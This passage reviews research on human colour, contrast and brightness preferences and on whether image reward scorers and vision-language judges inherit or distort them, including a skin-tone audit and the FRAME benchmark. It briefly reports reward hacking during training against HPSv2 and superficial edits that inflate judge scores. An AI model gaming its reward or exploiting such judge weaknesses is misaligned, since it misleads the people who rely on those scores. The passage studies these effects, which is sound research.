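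In *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020) raised the saturation of digital copies of 16 impressionist and expressionist paintings by 50 to 80 per cent. They showed the original and altered versions to 72 psychology students, who served as laypeople, and 75 students of art history or design. Both groups rated the pictures one at a time from 0 to 100, first after seeing each for a tenth of a second and later with no time limit.

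| Viewers | Original | More saturated | Share of variance explained (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 46.5 | 49.4 | 0.168 |
| Art and design students | 49.8 | 49.2 | 0.009 |

The laypeople's preference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but amounted to only about three points. The art students had no significant preference. They found the more saturated versions more confusing, and both groups found them more surprising.

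These results can be reconciled with a peak at 1.2. Laypeople still liked an increase of 50 per cent or more, but the researchers deliberately chose paintings with muted colours and avoided changes that might look garish. A muted picture needs a larger increase to reach the level of colour people like best. Kumakura and colleagues similarly found that whether viewers preferred the original or a more saturated version depended on the original's chroma.

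Time to think can also matter. Reymond and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who knew more about art liked brightly coloured kitsch paintings less after half a second or six seconds than after a tenth of a second. A quick choice would therefore overstate how much those viewers like such paintings after a longer look.

### Natural hues, and a problem with side-by-side choices

People care about hue as well as saturation. Nascimento, Albers and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Naturalness and aesthetics of colors*, rotated all the hues of paintings and natural scenes around the colour circle, so that reds might become greens, for example. The method aims to leave saturation and lightness unchanged. Ratings of naturalness and preference followed similar curves, and both peaked close to the original colours. In a second experiment with more pictures, people chose the most natural or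 the most preferred of five rotations, and the two choices tended to agree.

People seem to prefer a picture's original hues when it shows recognisable objects. In *Effects of hue and orientation on naturalness and preference*, people gave upright pictures of recognisable subjects an average preference rating of 3.30 with their original hues and 3.09 with rotated ones, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference in naturalness was larger, 3.73 against 3.22. For abstract art, which has no sky or skin to make a hue look wrong, the rotated versions scored about the same as the originals on both measures.

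Laeng, Øvervoll and Ala-Pettersen (2025), in *Original art paintings are chosen over their “color-rotated” versions*, offer colour contrast as a different explanation for such preferences. They measured it in 22 abstract paintings as how far the pixels' colours lie from the painting's average colour, with extra weight for saturated pixels. The average was 1.22 for the originals, 1.10 after a 90-degree rotation and 1.00 after 180 degrees, so rotation lowers colour contrast as well as changing hue. This is probably partly because some rotated colours fall outside what a screen can show, and the procedure reduces their saturation to fit.

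Laeng and colleagues then made versions of the paintings with more or less colour contrast. When forced to choose between two versions, people preferred the one with more contrast, whether or not it was the original. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also went to it. But when people saw the originals and the rotated versions one at a time, their ratings and pupil sizes did not differ. The researchers conclude that forced choices alone are a doubtful guide to what people really like.

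Their warning applies to preference pairs. The labels behind PickScore and HPSv2 may partly record which picture caught the eye first. If so, they overstate the preference for colour contrast that the same people would show when looking at a single picture, as most users eventually do. The inverted U in the 2009 replication came from ratings of single pictures, and the peak might well be higher in side-by-side comparisons.

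### Single colours are a poor guide to photographs

Much research on colour preference uses plain patches. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which more saturated patches felt more pleasant and more exciting, and Reymond and colleagues cite work in which Western adults preferred saturated colours as long as they were not "too vivid". These findings don't establish that people want saturated pictures, because a patch has no subject that could look unnatural. In the simplified formula, *a* would be close to zero for a patch, so preference would peak at a very high saturation.

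In the greyscale experiments, adding colour made unpleasant photographs slightly more unpleasant, perhaps because the colour of blood makes an injury easier to recognise. This is evidence that colour is not pleasant in itself. A scorer that learned only that colour is pleasant would get those photographs wrong.

### Contrast

Experiments on contrast have produced results similar to those for saturation. Kuijsters and colleagues describe an earlier test in which people preferred black-and-white pictures with more contrast than the originals, although they realised that the result looked somewhat unnatural. *Individual Contrast Preferences in Natural Images* (Cherepkova, Amirshahi and Pedersen, 2024) describes a study by Calabria and Fairchild that used paired comparisons of five pictures. Preference rose with contrast up to a point and then fell, and the best level differed from picture to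 picture.

Cherepkova and colleagues then looked for differences between people. They showed observers a landscape photograph at low, medium and high contrast, asked which version they preferred, and used the answer to choose the next three versions. If the observer chose the middle version, the differences between versions halved. If the observer chose lower contrast twice in a row, or higher contrast twice in a row, the differences doubled. After 10 to 30 rounds, the observer's choices had settled on one level of contrast, and the remaining differences were too small to see. The study recorded the preferred level of each of 22 observers for each of 499 photographs.

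The observers fell into three groups, which preferred low, natural and high contrast. Training a scorer on pooled choices can hide such groups. Suppose half the raters choose the picture with more contrast 70 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 30 per cent of the time. The pooled win rate is 50 per cent, so the scorer learns to ignore contrast, although every rater cares about it. If the first group is larger or judges more pairs, the scorer learns a weaker form of that group's preference and applies it to everyone.

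The sample was unusual, since 25 of the 37 people who took part in at least some of the experiment had a background in image processing or photography. The method also changed saturation, because it applied an S-shaped curve to the red, green and blue values, which makes high values higher and low values lower. For example, a simpler contrast increase that moves every value 20 per cent further from 128 turns the terracotta pixel from 200, 120, 80 into about 214, 118, 70 and raises its HSV saturation from 0.6 to 0.67. Some observers who chose high contrast may therefore have wanted more colour, which makes the older result from black-and-white pictures especially useful.

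### Brightness

The laboratory evidence for a taste for brighter pictures is much weaker. The most relevant experiment is by Dijk, Verbeek and colleagues (2002), in *The Effect of Gamma and Chroma on the Perception of Color Images*, who changed luminance and chroma separately and together. For luminance they used a gamma curve, which raises each pixel's value to a power:

Y′ = Y^γ

With Y on a scale from 0 to 1, changing γ shifts the tones between black and white but leaves black and white themselves unchanged. A γ of 0.8 raises the L* of an 18 per cent grey card from about 50 to about 57. A γ above 1 darkens the picture.

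The researchers combined four values of gamma with four chroma multipliers on two standard test pictures. Both settings affected how much people liked the pictures, but no change to one or both improved on the originals. This is direct evidence against the idea that people simply prefer brighter pictures.

This is only one experiment, though, and its two standard test pictures were presumably well exposed already. The same change might improve an underexposed photo. The experiment also found no benefit from extra chroma, so it may have missed small improvements like those seen in Eindhoven. De Ridder's work at different lightness levels doesn't show whether people like a picture less for being dark, because his main result concerns how much extra colour they want in a darker picture.

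Brightness and saturation are easy to confuse, partly because people often call vivid colours "bright". Saturation can also affect how bright a colour looks. Laeng and colleagues mention the Helmholtz–Kohlrausch effect, in which red or blue looks brighter than a yellow or green of the same luminance. More generally, a strongly saturated colour can look brighter than a pale one that gives off as much light. A rater who chooses the "brighter" of two pictures may therefore be choosing the more saturated one.

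The evidence therefore supports the inheritance view better for saturation and contrast than for brightness. If a scorer rates a well-exposed photograph higher each time someone lightens it, these experiments show no matching human preference, though contest and crowd ratings might.

### Different people, places and screens

People trained in art had a weaker preference for extra saturation in the study by Reymond and colleagues. Reymond and colleagues also cite research on websites in which people with a doctorate reacted worst to very colourful pages. Either finding could reflect age or habits as much as training. Still, they suggest that a scorer trained on art students' ratings would reward saturation less than one trained on the general public's.

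Evidence from different cultures is harder to interpret. *Effects of visual diet on colour discrimination and preference* compared people in Sussex, England, with people in Quito and Esmeraldas, Ecuador. The researchers used abstract patchworks whose colours varied along different lines, such as from blue to yellow or from green to magenta. They also measured natural scenes in each place. In all three, saturation was highest along the blue-yellow line and lowest along the green-magenta line.

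Participants in Sussex had a clear favourite among these colour ranges, while those in Esmeraldas had no significant preference. But the Esmeraldas group rated the patchworks one at a time, whereas the main Sussex and Quito groups ranked sets of them. When people in Sussex used both methods, the favourite stayed the same, but ratings seemed less sensitive to differences in preference, so some of the apparent cultural difference may come from the method. The experiment also varied the direction of colour instead of its strength, so it can't show whether people everywhere prefer photographs at 1.2 times their original saturation.

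Ordinary differences between screens may not matter much. In Lin and colleagues' first experiment, participants used their own devices at home, and the effect of colour on pleasant photographs was about as consistent as in the laboratory (d_z of 1.10 and 1.22). But that test only compared colour with no colour. Screens probably matter more near the top of the saturation range, where some displays can show a deep red and others can only show a less saturated one.

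### What an accurate scorer would do

A graded edit test of a scorer could apply the Eindhoven method to real photographs. As chroma rises from zero, an accurate scorer's output should climb quickly at first and then more slowly. It should peak at or slightly above the original chroma, probably between 1.0 and 1.4 times that level, and then level off or fall. The peak should come at a lower multiple for a portrait than for a pile of shirts, and at a higher one for a photograph that starts out muted. For a very dark picture, the peak should be close to the version that looks most natural.

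In the replication, people rated pictures lower at 1.8 than at 1.2, and even on the wide-gamut screen their ratings leveled off past the preferred level. A scorer whose scores kept rising, so that it preferred 1.8 to 1.2 in most photographs, would clearly have gone beyond human taste.

Generated pictures need an extra step because they have no original to serve as 1.0. If a generator already produces colours 30 per cent stronger than those of a comparable photograph, people may prefer a version with less colour, and an accurate scorer should score that version higher. An experimenter could use Kumakura and colleagues' procedure to find the chroma people like best for each generated picture, then check whether the scorer's highest score falls at the same chroma.

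## What photo contests and crowd ratings teach a scorer

Scorers learn from contest votes, crowd ratings and choices between generated pictures, so they can inherit a human taste for colour only if those labels reflect it. The labels can miss a taste that people have, or contain a colour pattern that has nothing to do with taste.

### Who rated the pictures behind LAION-Aesthetics

The 2022 aesthetic predictor was trained on three collections of pictures scored from 1 to 10. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the collections through code repositories, documentation and an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains how the predictor was made.

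| | AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of the total | 60 per cent | 34 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Origin of the pictures | DPChallenge, a photo-contest website | image generators | the web |
| Raters | DPChallenge voters | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Average ratings per picture | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

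Most of the training pictures are therefore contest photographs from 2002 to 2012. DPChallenge is in English, and Taylor and colleagues infer that its voters were mostly Western photographers. In the Simulacra collection, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 per cent of the ratings. According to its documentation, their taste will lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

Schuhmann included each collection in the training data once, a choice again based on personal taste. A generated picture that one volunteer rated therefore counts as much as a photograph with 210 votes. According to *NIMA* (2017), the votes on roughly half of AVA's photographs have a standard deviation above 1.4. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the average of 210 votes has a standard error of about 0.1, while a single vote can easily be off by more than a point. If the few dozen people who gave most of the Simulacra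 ratings shared a liking for glowing fantasy colours, more ratings from them would not average it out.

### Contest votes depend on the theme

On DPChallenge, members enter photographs in contests with titles such as "Skyscape", and voters score each entry from 1 to 10. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) collects the results of 963 such contests, with 78 to 549 votes per photograph. A high score can mean that a photograph is beautiful, shows technical skill or answers the theme cleverly.

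Photos on gloomy themes got low scores, averaging 4.79 for "Despair", 4.80 for "Fear" and 4.95 for "Shadows", compared with about 5.5 for the whole collection. Murray and colleagues warn that without this context it is hard to know what a model trained on such scores has learned.

Suppose the entries for "Shadows" have an average lightness of 30 and those in a typical contest have 50 (both figures are invented), and voters in both contests are indifferent to lightness. The typical contest's entries still score 0.55 points higher, so a scorer could learn to associate lightness with higher scores. Comparing each photograph only with others in its own contest would prevent this mistake. The LAION predictor learned from the plain averages, which Taylor and colleagues criticise for this reason.

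### Colour barely predicts contest scores

In AVA as a whole, gloomy themes don't have enough influence to make dark photographs score lower. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues, 2025) compared AVA's scores with eight measures of lightness, colour and contrast. The strongest correlation was −0.034, for lightness, so lighter photographs scored very slightly lower. Lightness accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores.

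Saturation, lightness and contrast each go with higher ratings in some collections and lower ratings in others. Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies (2023), in *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality*, found this using 500 random pictures from each of 12 rated collections, including photographs and paintings. Their most negative correlation, −0.34, was for lightness in a collection of paintings, where people preferred the darker ones. For AVA, the best model used three image properties, none of them a colour measure, and explained 14 per cent of the variation in scores.

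Whether a study finds a link between colour and ratings may depend on what the raters were asked, even for the same photographs. About 4,000 of AVA's photographs have both contest scores and ratings from an online survey that asked about aesthetic quality without a contest theme. The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.49. Bartho and colleagues report that the best models of the contest scores left colour out, but they don't report this for the survey ratings.

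None of these correlations shows what people would choose if only the colour changed. A sunset is more saturated than a car park, and people may prefer it for other reasons. A skilled photographer waits for good light, frames the scene well and edits the colours, so vivid photographs may win because of their framing.

Voters can also have a real taste for colour without their ratings correlating with saturation. "Black and white" is the second most common subject tag in AVA, and a good black-and-white portrait has a saturation of zero. Contestants also adjust their photographs before entering them. In the simplified formula based on the laboratory work, quality hardly changes near the best saturation level. If most contestants get each photograph close to its own best level, the remaining differences in saturation will barely affect the votes, however much the voters care about colour.

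The contest scores are therefore unlikely to be why the LAION predictor favours bright images, as Krea reported. The cause could be the other 40 per cent of the training pictures or the CLIP embedding that the predictor uses as input. Neither Taylor and colleagues nor Parraga and colleagues measured the colours of those other pictures.

### Natural scenes without contest themes

Parraga and colleagues built their own collection to reduce the influence of subject matter. They gathered 5,684 photographs of natural scenes such as trees, rocks and water, leaving out people, animals, man-made objects and obvious postcard views. Most of these photographs were attractive, so they also needed ugly ones.

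Researchers gave 40 students a program called the Uglifier, with sliders for lightness, contrast, colour, blur and noise. The students made 919 pictures as beautiful as they could and 872 as ugly as they could. The researchers then applied recorded "ugly" edits at random to another 2,951 photographs. More than 10,000 people online rated the full set of 10,426 pictures from 1 (very ugly) to 5 (very beautiful), with 100 ratings for each picture. Raters first saw ten extreme examples so that they knew the range.

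The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the ratings. Colourfulness uses a CIELAB version of the formula given earlier, and the multiscale measures compare neighbouring areas at several sizes.

| Measure | Unedited scenes | All pictures | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lightness | −0.017 | −0.135 | −0.034 |
| HSV saturation | 0.256 | −0.088 | 0.002 |
| Average chroma | 0.200 | −0.224 | −0.015 |
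| Colourfulness | 0.356 | −0.029 | −0.008 |
| Multiscale contrast in lightness | 0.332 | 0.498 | 0.008 |
| Multiscale contrast in colour | 0.406 | 0.272 | 0.017 |
| Global contrast factor | −0.004 | 0.220 | 0.004 |

(The paper's own table gives the lightness figure for all pictures as +0.135, but its text gives −0.135. The negative value is more plausible because the uglified pictures were lighter on average.)

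Lightness had no detectable relation to beauty in the unedited scenes (p = 0.19). The unedited pictures had an average lightness of 45.0, compared with 45.5 for the ones the students made more beautiful and 49.5 for the ones they made uglier. These averages could hide some useful corrections, such as brightening a murky forest and darkening a washed-out sky. But the students did not generally make pictures lighter when trying to beautify them, which agrees with the gamma experiment by Dijk and colleagues.

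Beautifying the pictures did raise their contrast. The global contrast factor, a measure weighted to match human perception, averaged 13.1 for the beautified pictures, 10.0 for the unedited ones and 8.4 for the uglified ones. In the unedited scenes, however, ratings were clearly related to multiscale contrast but not to the global contrast factor. Whether contrast predicts beauty can therefore depend on the formula used to measure it, so a single number for "contrast" in a study of scorers calls for caution.

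Among unedited pictures, more colourful scenes got higher ratings. Saturation accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in ratings and colourfulness for about 13 per cent. Adding the edited pictures erased or reversed these correlations because the students had made some pictures ugly by draining the colour and others by exaggerating it. The ugly pictures therefore clustered at both the low and high ends of the saturation range.

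That pattern fits the inverted U from the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence because the edits often combined several changes. A picture with glaring colours might also have had noise, blur or a green sky, so the low ratings can't all be due to saturation.

For training a scorer, the comparison between the columns matters more than any single correlation. A straight line fitted to the unedited scenes would reward extra saturation, while one fitted to all the pictures would slightly penalise it, even though the same crowd rated both sets. The earlier example of an imaginary public gave the same result.

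Parraga and colleagues suggest that AVA doesn't show these correlations because the subjects of its photos mask them. A red car is an ordinary sight, so saturated colour may have less effect in a photo of one than in a landscape. They also suggest that DPChallenge's amateur photographers may have unusual tastes. The contestants' editing could also be the reason, and these data can't separate that explanation from the other two.

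### What the predictor came to reward

Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online collection of mostly modern Western art. In WikiArt, the median score was 5.97 for cityscapes and 5.90 for portraits, but 4.94 for abstract paintings. The researchers conclude that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty, and suggest that this may be because most of its training pictures are photographs.

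Judging by the museum results, "photorealism" is a slightly inaccurate term for what the predictor rewards. It seems to give higher scores to recognisable views of places and people, whether or not they look like photographs. The museum's photographs had a median score of 5.40, below the 5.73 for its European paintings. Only 177 of the museum's pictures reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 15 photographs.

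The audit did not measure colour, but some of its results are hard to explain by a simple taste for vividness. Pop art, which is often brightly coloured, had a median score of 5.05, and only 2 of 1,483 examples reached 6.5. Édouard Cortès's paintings of Paris streets, often at dusk, had a median of 7.09. But many of the museum's photographs are probably old and monochrome, so their lack of colour may help explain why they scored below the paintings.

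A preference for certain subjects can also change colours indirectly. About half of the LAION images that score 6.5 or more come from 25 websites, and artists and photographers share or sell their work on several of them. If such pictures are more colourful than others on the web, filtering by score will give a generator more colourful training data, even if the predictor does not respond to colour.

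### Phone photographs and filters

There is less research on colour in phone photographs than one might expect, given that people choose between such photographs every day. In *Swipes and Saves*, Leder, Hakala and colleagues (2022), including two co-authors from the phone maker Huawei, reviewed work on what makes phone photographs appealing. They write that people often prefer saturated colours and use filters to get them, but presumably only as long as the picture still looks natural. They also write that people associate brightness with positive feelings, but this claim draws on many kinds of stimuli, and the review includes no blind test in which people compared lighter and darker versions of the same photograph.

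A public vote between two phone cameras wouldn't settle whether people prefer bright, saturated pictures, because the cameras' photographs usually differ in sharpness, exposure and colour at once. Like counts have a similar problem, since people choose which photographs to filter and which to post.

The review's most useful hypothesis is that people quickly reject photographs that are too dark or out of focus while swiping, but care more about content and framing when they later choose a favourite to keep or share. If this is right, brightness matters mainly until a photograph is bright enough to avoid rejection. Lightening an underexposed party photograph would help it, but lightening a well-exposed one would make no difference. A scorer trained on quick choices, in which many dark pictures lose, might wrongly give higher scores to brighter pictures even when they are all bright enough.

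### What the labellers were asked, and how often they agreed

Many of HPSv2's prompts came from users who had added strings of style words, some of them contradictory. A language model removed these words to make the prompts easier to understand, which left labellers with less guidance about colour. A word such as "moody" or "neon" indicates how dark or vivid a picture should be, and without it a labeller has to rely more on general taste. The clean-up may therefore have strengthened whatever colour preference the labellers had.

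Agreement between labellers was modest. Shen and colleagues at Tencent cite earlier reports of 65.7 per cent agreement on ImageReward's test set and 59.7 per cent on HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2. Wu and colleagues reported 78.1 per cent on their own test set. Shen and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from the choice of pairs or how agreement was counted.

These percentages are easier to interpret with a small calculation. If each labeller picks the more popular picture with probability p, two labellers agree with probability

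agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

because they either both pick the favourite or both pick the other picture. If all pairs were equally close, the favourite would win 78 per cent of the time in ImageReward's test set. For HPDv2 it would win 72 per cent of the time on the lower figure and 87 per cent on the higher one.

A scorer can learn a colour preference even when its labellers disagree, because random differences between them largely cancel over many choices while a consistent preference remains. With HPDv2's 798,090 choices, the standard error of an overall win rate is about 0.06 percentage points if the choices are independent. A 51 per cent preference for the more vivid picture would therefore be obvious if the pictures in each pair differed only in colour, but in practice they differ in many other ways.

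### Do the more vivid pictures win?

Only the inpainting follow-up by Shen and colleagues seems to have compared winners and losers directly on colour. In its GPT-4 ratings, winners scored higher on colour than losers in HPSv2's data but not in Pick-a-Pic's. HPSv2's winners also led by 3.6 points on composition, almost as much as on colour, which fits the earlier suggestion that many of them won because they came from better generators.

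Nobody appears to have published the same comparison with measured lightness, chroma and contrast. It would be feasible, because researchers have already analysed the pairs for gender. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) selected pairs in which one picture shows a man and the other a woman, and grouped them by the activity in the caption. Labellers preferred the men for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, while Pick-a-Pic's users preferred the women for 11 of 18. Both results could be due to chance. If people had no preference, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time in HPDv2 and 48 per cent in Pick-a-Pic.

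A regression would make better use of the data than counting wins. LMSYS (2024), which ran a public leaderboard of chatbots, faced a similar problem because voters might favour long or heavily formatted answers. It added answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists to a Bradley–Terry model, to estimate a coefficient for each feature alongside the strength of each chatbot.

For pictures, this would extend the equation with generator strengths and a colour term given earlier:

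log-odds(picture 1 beats picture 2) = (s₁ − s₂) + aΔL + bΔC + qΔ(C²) + kΔK + fΔF

Each Δ is the value for picture 1 minus the value for picture 2. L is average lightness, C is average chroma, K is contrast and F is a measure of how well the picture fits the prompt. The coefficients a, b, q, k and f show how much each difference affects the choice. If b is positive and q is negative, labellers like more colour up to a peak at

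C = −b / (2q)

and less beyond it. A similar squared term for lightness would show whether people merely avoid dark pictures or keep preferring lighter ones.

Pairs of pictures made by the same generator with the same settings would be the most informative, because s₁ and s₂ then cancel. Suppose a typical difference in chroma raises the more colourful picture's win rate from 50 to 52 per cent, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.08. With 10,000 such pairs, the standard error would be about 0.02, so that many would be enough to detect the effect clearly.

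Even then, the more colourful picture might show a sunlit street and the other a cloudy one. Researchers could remove that difference by mixing in pairs that differ only in saturation or lightness, like those proposed for the colour version of the face study.

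## How scorers respond when only brightness or colour changes

A graded edit test scores a picture and copies of it in which only one property has changed, such as brightness or colour. For each copy, the experimenter records

Δ(d) = score of the copy edited by amount d − score of the original

Every copy has the same subject and framing, so their effects cancel out. Averaging Δ over many pictures gives a curve, which would keep rising if the scorer rewards brightness without limit and would peak if it has learned an inverted U.

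The whole curve matters because a straight line fitted to it can mislead. Suppose darkening a face by 15 units of L* lowers its score by 0.09 and lightening it by the same amount lowers it by 0.06. The fitted line slopes slightly upwards, as if lightening a face raised its score, although both edits lowered it.

### Lightening and darkening real faces

The closest thing to such a test for brightness is *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, an August 2026 audit of scorers for skin-tone bias. It used 210 photographs from FairFace, a public collection of faces, and shifted the lightness (L*) of the skin by −15, −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 and 15 units, blending the edges, to produce 1,470 pictures. The audit used "a photo" as the prompt for scorers that need one, so how well each picture matched the text should have mattered little.

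The audit sums up each curve with two numbers, which it defines in words. The fidelity index is the size of the penalty on both sides of the original, and the asymmetry is any remaining preference for one direction. Formulas that fit its description are

fidelity index = −[Δ(+15) + Δ(−15)] / 2

asymmetry = Δ(+15) − Δ(−15)

A positive index means the edits lowered the score on average, and a positive asymmetry means lighter skin scored higher than darker skin. The audit ran the same test on 54 faces generated by SDXL. An asterisk marks values that could be due to chance.

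| Scorer | Index, real faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Index, generated faces | Asymmetry, generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 0.074 | 0.032 | −0.005* | −0.211 |
| PickScore | 0.088 | −0.008* | 0.256 | −0.051* |
| ImageReward | 0.012* | 0.016* | −0.019* | 0.014* |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 | −0.0027 |

On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore gave lower scores both when the skin was lightened and when it was darkened. By the formulas above, lightening lowered the LAION-Aesthetics score by 0.058 points and darkening lowered it by 0.090. People's preferences would predict this inverted U, and it agrees with the gamma experiment by Dijk and colleagues, in which no change in brightness improved on the original. Krea reported that the LAION predictor favours bright images, but lightening a face does not automatically raise its score.

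### Skin, background, hue and blur

A scorer never sees the original photograph, so something in the edited picture itself must lower the score. To test whether it was the skin, the audit applied the same shifts to everything except the skin. The penalty was 0.81 times as large for LAION-Aesthetics and 1.22 times as large for PickScore, and neither figure differs clearly from 1. The audit concludes that the scorers react to departures from the original and not to skin tone.

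A mismatch between face and background could explain the lower scores equally well. Lightening a face by 15 units and darkening its background by 15 units both leave the face 15 units lighter relative to its surroundings, and either change may make it look pasted in. Shifting the whole picture at once would keep face and background consistent, but the audit has no such test, so its evidence about whole-image brightness is indirect.

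Two further controls edited the entire image. One rotated all hues by 10, 20 or 30 degrees in either direction at constant lightness, and the other softened the image. The table gives the fidelity index for each, where a negative number means the edit raised the score.

| Scorer | Background lightness | Hue | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.436 |
| PickScore | 0.108 | 0.095 | −0.354 |
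| ImageReward | 0.010* | −0.040 | 0.162 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0020 | −0.0039 | −0.0132 |

Only LAION-Aesthetics gave lower scores to every kind of edit, and its scores were about six times as sensitive to blur as to skin lightness. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred images, which supports the suspicion of Shen and colleagues at Tencent that it favours smooth images. ImageReward and HPSv2 gave higher scores to faces with the wrong hues, although both were trained on human choices and people in the laboratory experiments disliked such shifts.

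### Why generated faces gave a different answer

The LAION predictor's inverted U disappeared on generated faces. Darkening the skin raised the score by about 0.11 and lightening it lowered the score by about 0.10. The audit treats this as an artefact of differences in how SDXL renders lighter and darker skin. But each face was compared only with copies of itself, so differences between faces can't explain the result on their own.

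A simpler possibility is that the generated faces started out too light. If a scorer's preferred lightness is fixed and SDXL's faces are above it, darkening them brings them closer to it, while real photographs may already be close. Plotting the scores against the skin's final lightness, instead of the size of the shift, would test this.

The LAION predictor gave higher scores to generated faces with darker skin, the opposite of a taste for brightness. Whatever its cause, this result matters for the drift in image generators because a scorer scores generated pictures during training.

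The audit also measured what happens when someone picks the highest-scoring of four candidates. It described skin tone by an angle used in dermatology,

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

where a larger angle means lighter skin, and subtracted the result of picking at random. With LAION-Aesthetics, the chosen generated faces were 26.1 degrees darker. On real faces the shift was 0.2 degrees, which could easily be chance.

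### HPSv2's response is larger than it looks

HPSv2's fidelity index on real faces is about 90 times smaller than that of LAION-Aesthetics, and the audit calls the scorer practically insensitive. Yet picking the best of four by HPSv2 made the skin 4.3 degrees lighter (about two units of L* in these photographs), the largest shift of the four scorers on real faces. The audit attributes this to selection amplifying a tiny bias.

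Another possible explanation is that the audit doesn't put the scores on a common scale. Raw HPSv2 scores are mostly between 0.2 and 0.35, whereas PickScore's are usually multiplied by about 100 and come out near 22. The sizes of the audit's numbers suggest that it used these conventions. If so, HPSv2's figures must also be multiplied by 100 to be comparable. Its index then becomes −0.08, about as large as PickScore's 0.088 but with the opposite sign, and its asymmetry becomes 0.22. A gap of 0.22 gives the lighter version a 55 per cent chance of beating the darker one.

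Guo and colleagues scored the same pairs of pictures with several scorers, which allows a check that doesn't depend on this conversion. When FLUX.1-dev was asked for an unattractive picture, the result scored on average 0.035 lower than the plain version on HPSv2 and 0.319 lower on ImageReward, with both pictures scored against the plain caption. HPSv2's asymmetry on real faces is 6 per cent of its gap, and ImageReward's is 5 per cent. The two scorers' responses to lightness are therefore similar in size, although ImageReward's raw asymmetry is seven times HPSv2's. Blur raised HPSv2's score by more than a third of its gap, so HPSv2 is sensitive to blur.

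Choosing the best of four depends only on the order of the scores, so their units don't affect it. GRPO also removes the units when it divides by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues found that HPSv2's scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward's and that reward hacking began earlier with HPSv2. This would be expected if small raw differences still have a large effect on training.

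HPSv2's nearly flat scores are therefore poor evidence that it ignores lightness, nor are they evidence of a general preference for brightness. On generated faces, choosing the image HPSv2 scored highest out of four made the skin 14.3 degrees darker. Among the real faces, its asymmetry was positive for White and Middle Eastern faces and negative for Black faces, with about 30 faces in each group.

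All these results come from faces and from shifts of at most 15 units. The audit didn't change saturation or contrast, and it didn't include HPSv3 or any other scorer based on a vision-language model.

### Brightening pictures for a vision-language judge

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest experiment on vision-language models in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. They built a benchmark called FRAME from 500 DALL-E 3 pictures, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. They deliberately included many pictures that departed from their instructions. Eight models then scored how well each picture fitted its instruction, from 0 to 5, before and after edits that should not have changed the score. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

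| Pictures | Original score | Change with adjusted brightness | Change with black borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.65 | +4.2% | +7.3% |
| Animals | 1.17 | +6.4% | +11.1% |
| Illustrations | 1.62 | +4.3% | +2.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 1.78 | +3.1% | +4.2% |
| Outdoor scenes | 2.81 | −0.1% | +1.6% |

The gains look large as percentages because the original scores are low. The gain for people is 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Adding black borders raised GPT-4.1's score more than brightening did in four of the five groups, so a higher score after brightening need not reflect a taste for bright pictures.

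Reporting only the best result also inflates the gains. Hwang and colleagues tried 16 brightness factors, from 0.9 (darker) to 2.3, and reported the most effective one for each model and group. If brightness had no real effect and each factor moved the average score independently by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points, the best of 16 would still show a gain of about 0.07. That is as large as GPT-4.1's gain for people. They tried only seven border widths, so there was less room for luck in the border results.

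The best brightness factors don't suggest that the models generally prefer brighter pictures. Across the eight models and five groups, the best factor brightened the pictures in 34 cases and darkened them in 6. Fourteen of the 16 factors brighten, so picking at random would give about 35 brighter and 5 darker. GPT-4.1-mini's gain for people, listed under brightness, came from making the pictures 10 per cent darker. LLaVA-NEXT, an open model, may be an exception. Its best factor was 2.0 or higher in all five groups, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 tries.

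For GPT-4.1, none of the 16 factors raised the average score for outdoor scenes. The gain may have disappeared because the instructions for those scenes could specify the weather and a time of day, such as sunset or midnight, and brightening a midnight scene makes it fit its instruction less well.

With the ordinary prompt, adjusting the brightness raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score by 5.9 per cent over the four groups other than outdoor scenes. Telling the model to disregard superficial changes did not reduce the gain, which was 6.2 per cent. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gain was 5.7 per cent. Hwang and colleagues had already chosen the brightness factors using the ordinary prompt, so the gains with the other two prompts don't come simply from picking the highest of 16 results. GPT-4.1-mini does seem to respond to the edits, but in one of the four groups the edit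 darkened the images.

Multiplying pixel values to brighten a picture also raises its chroma, just as halving the terracotta pixel's values lowered its chroma. A factor of 1.7 pushes every value above 150 to the maximum of 255, which erases detail in light areas. A cleaner test would change only L* and stop before many pixels reach 255.

### Evidence on saturation

Saturation matters most for the drift to garish pictures, but nobody seems to have published a graded test of it on a current scorer. The gap is most obvious for HPSv2, whose choices led to vivid pictures in the inpainting experiment by Shen and colleagues.

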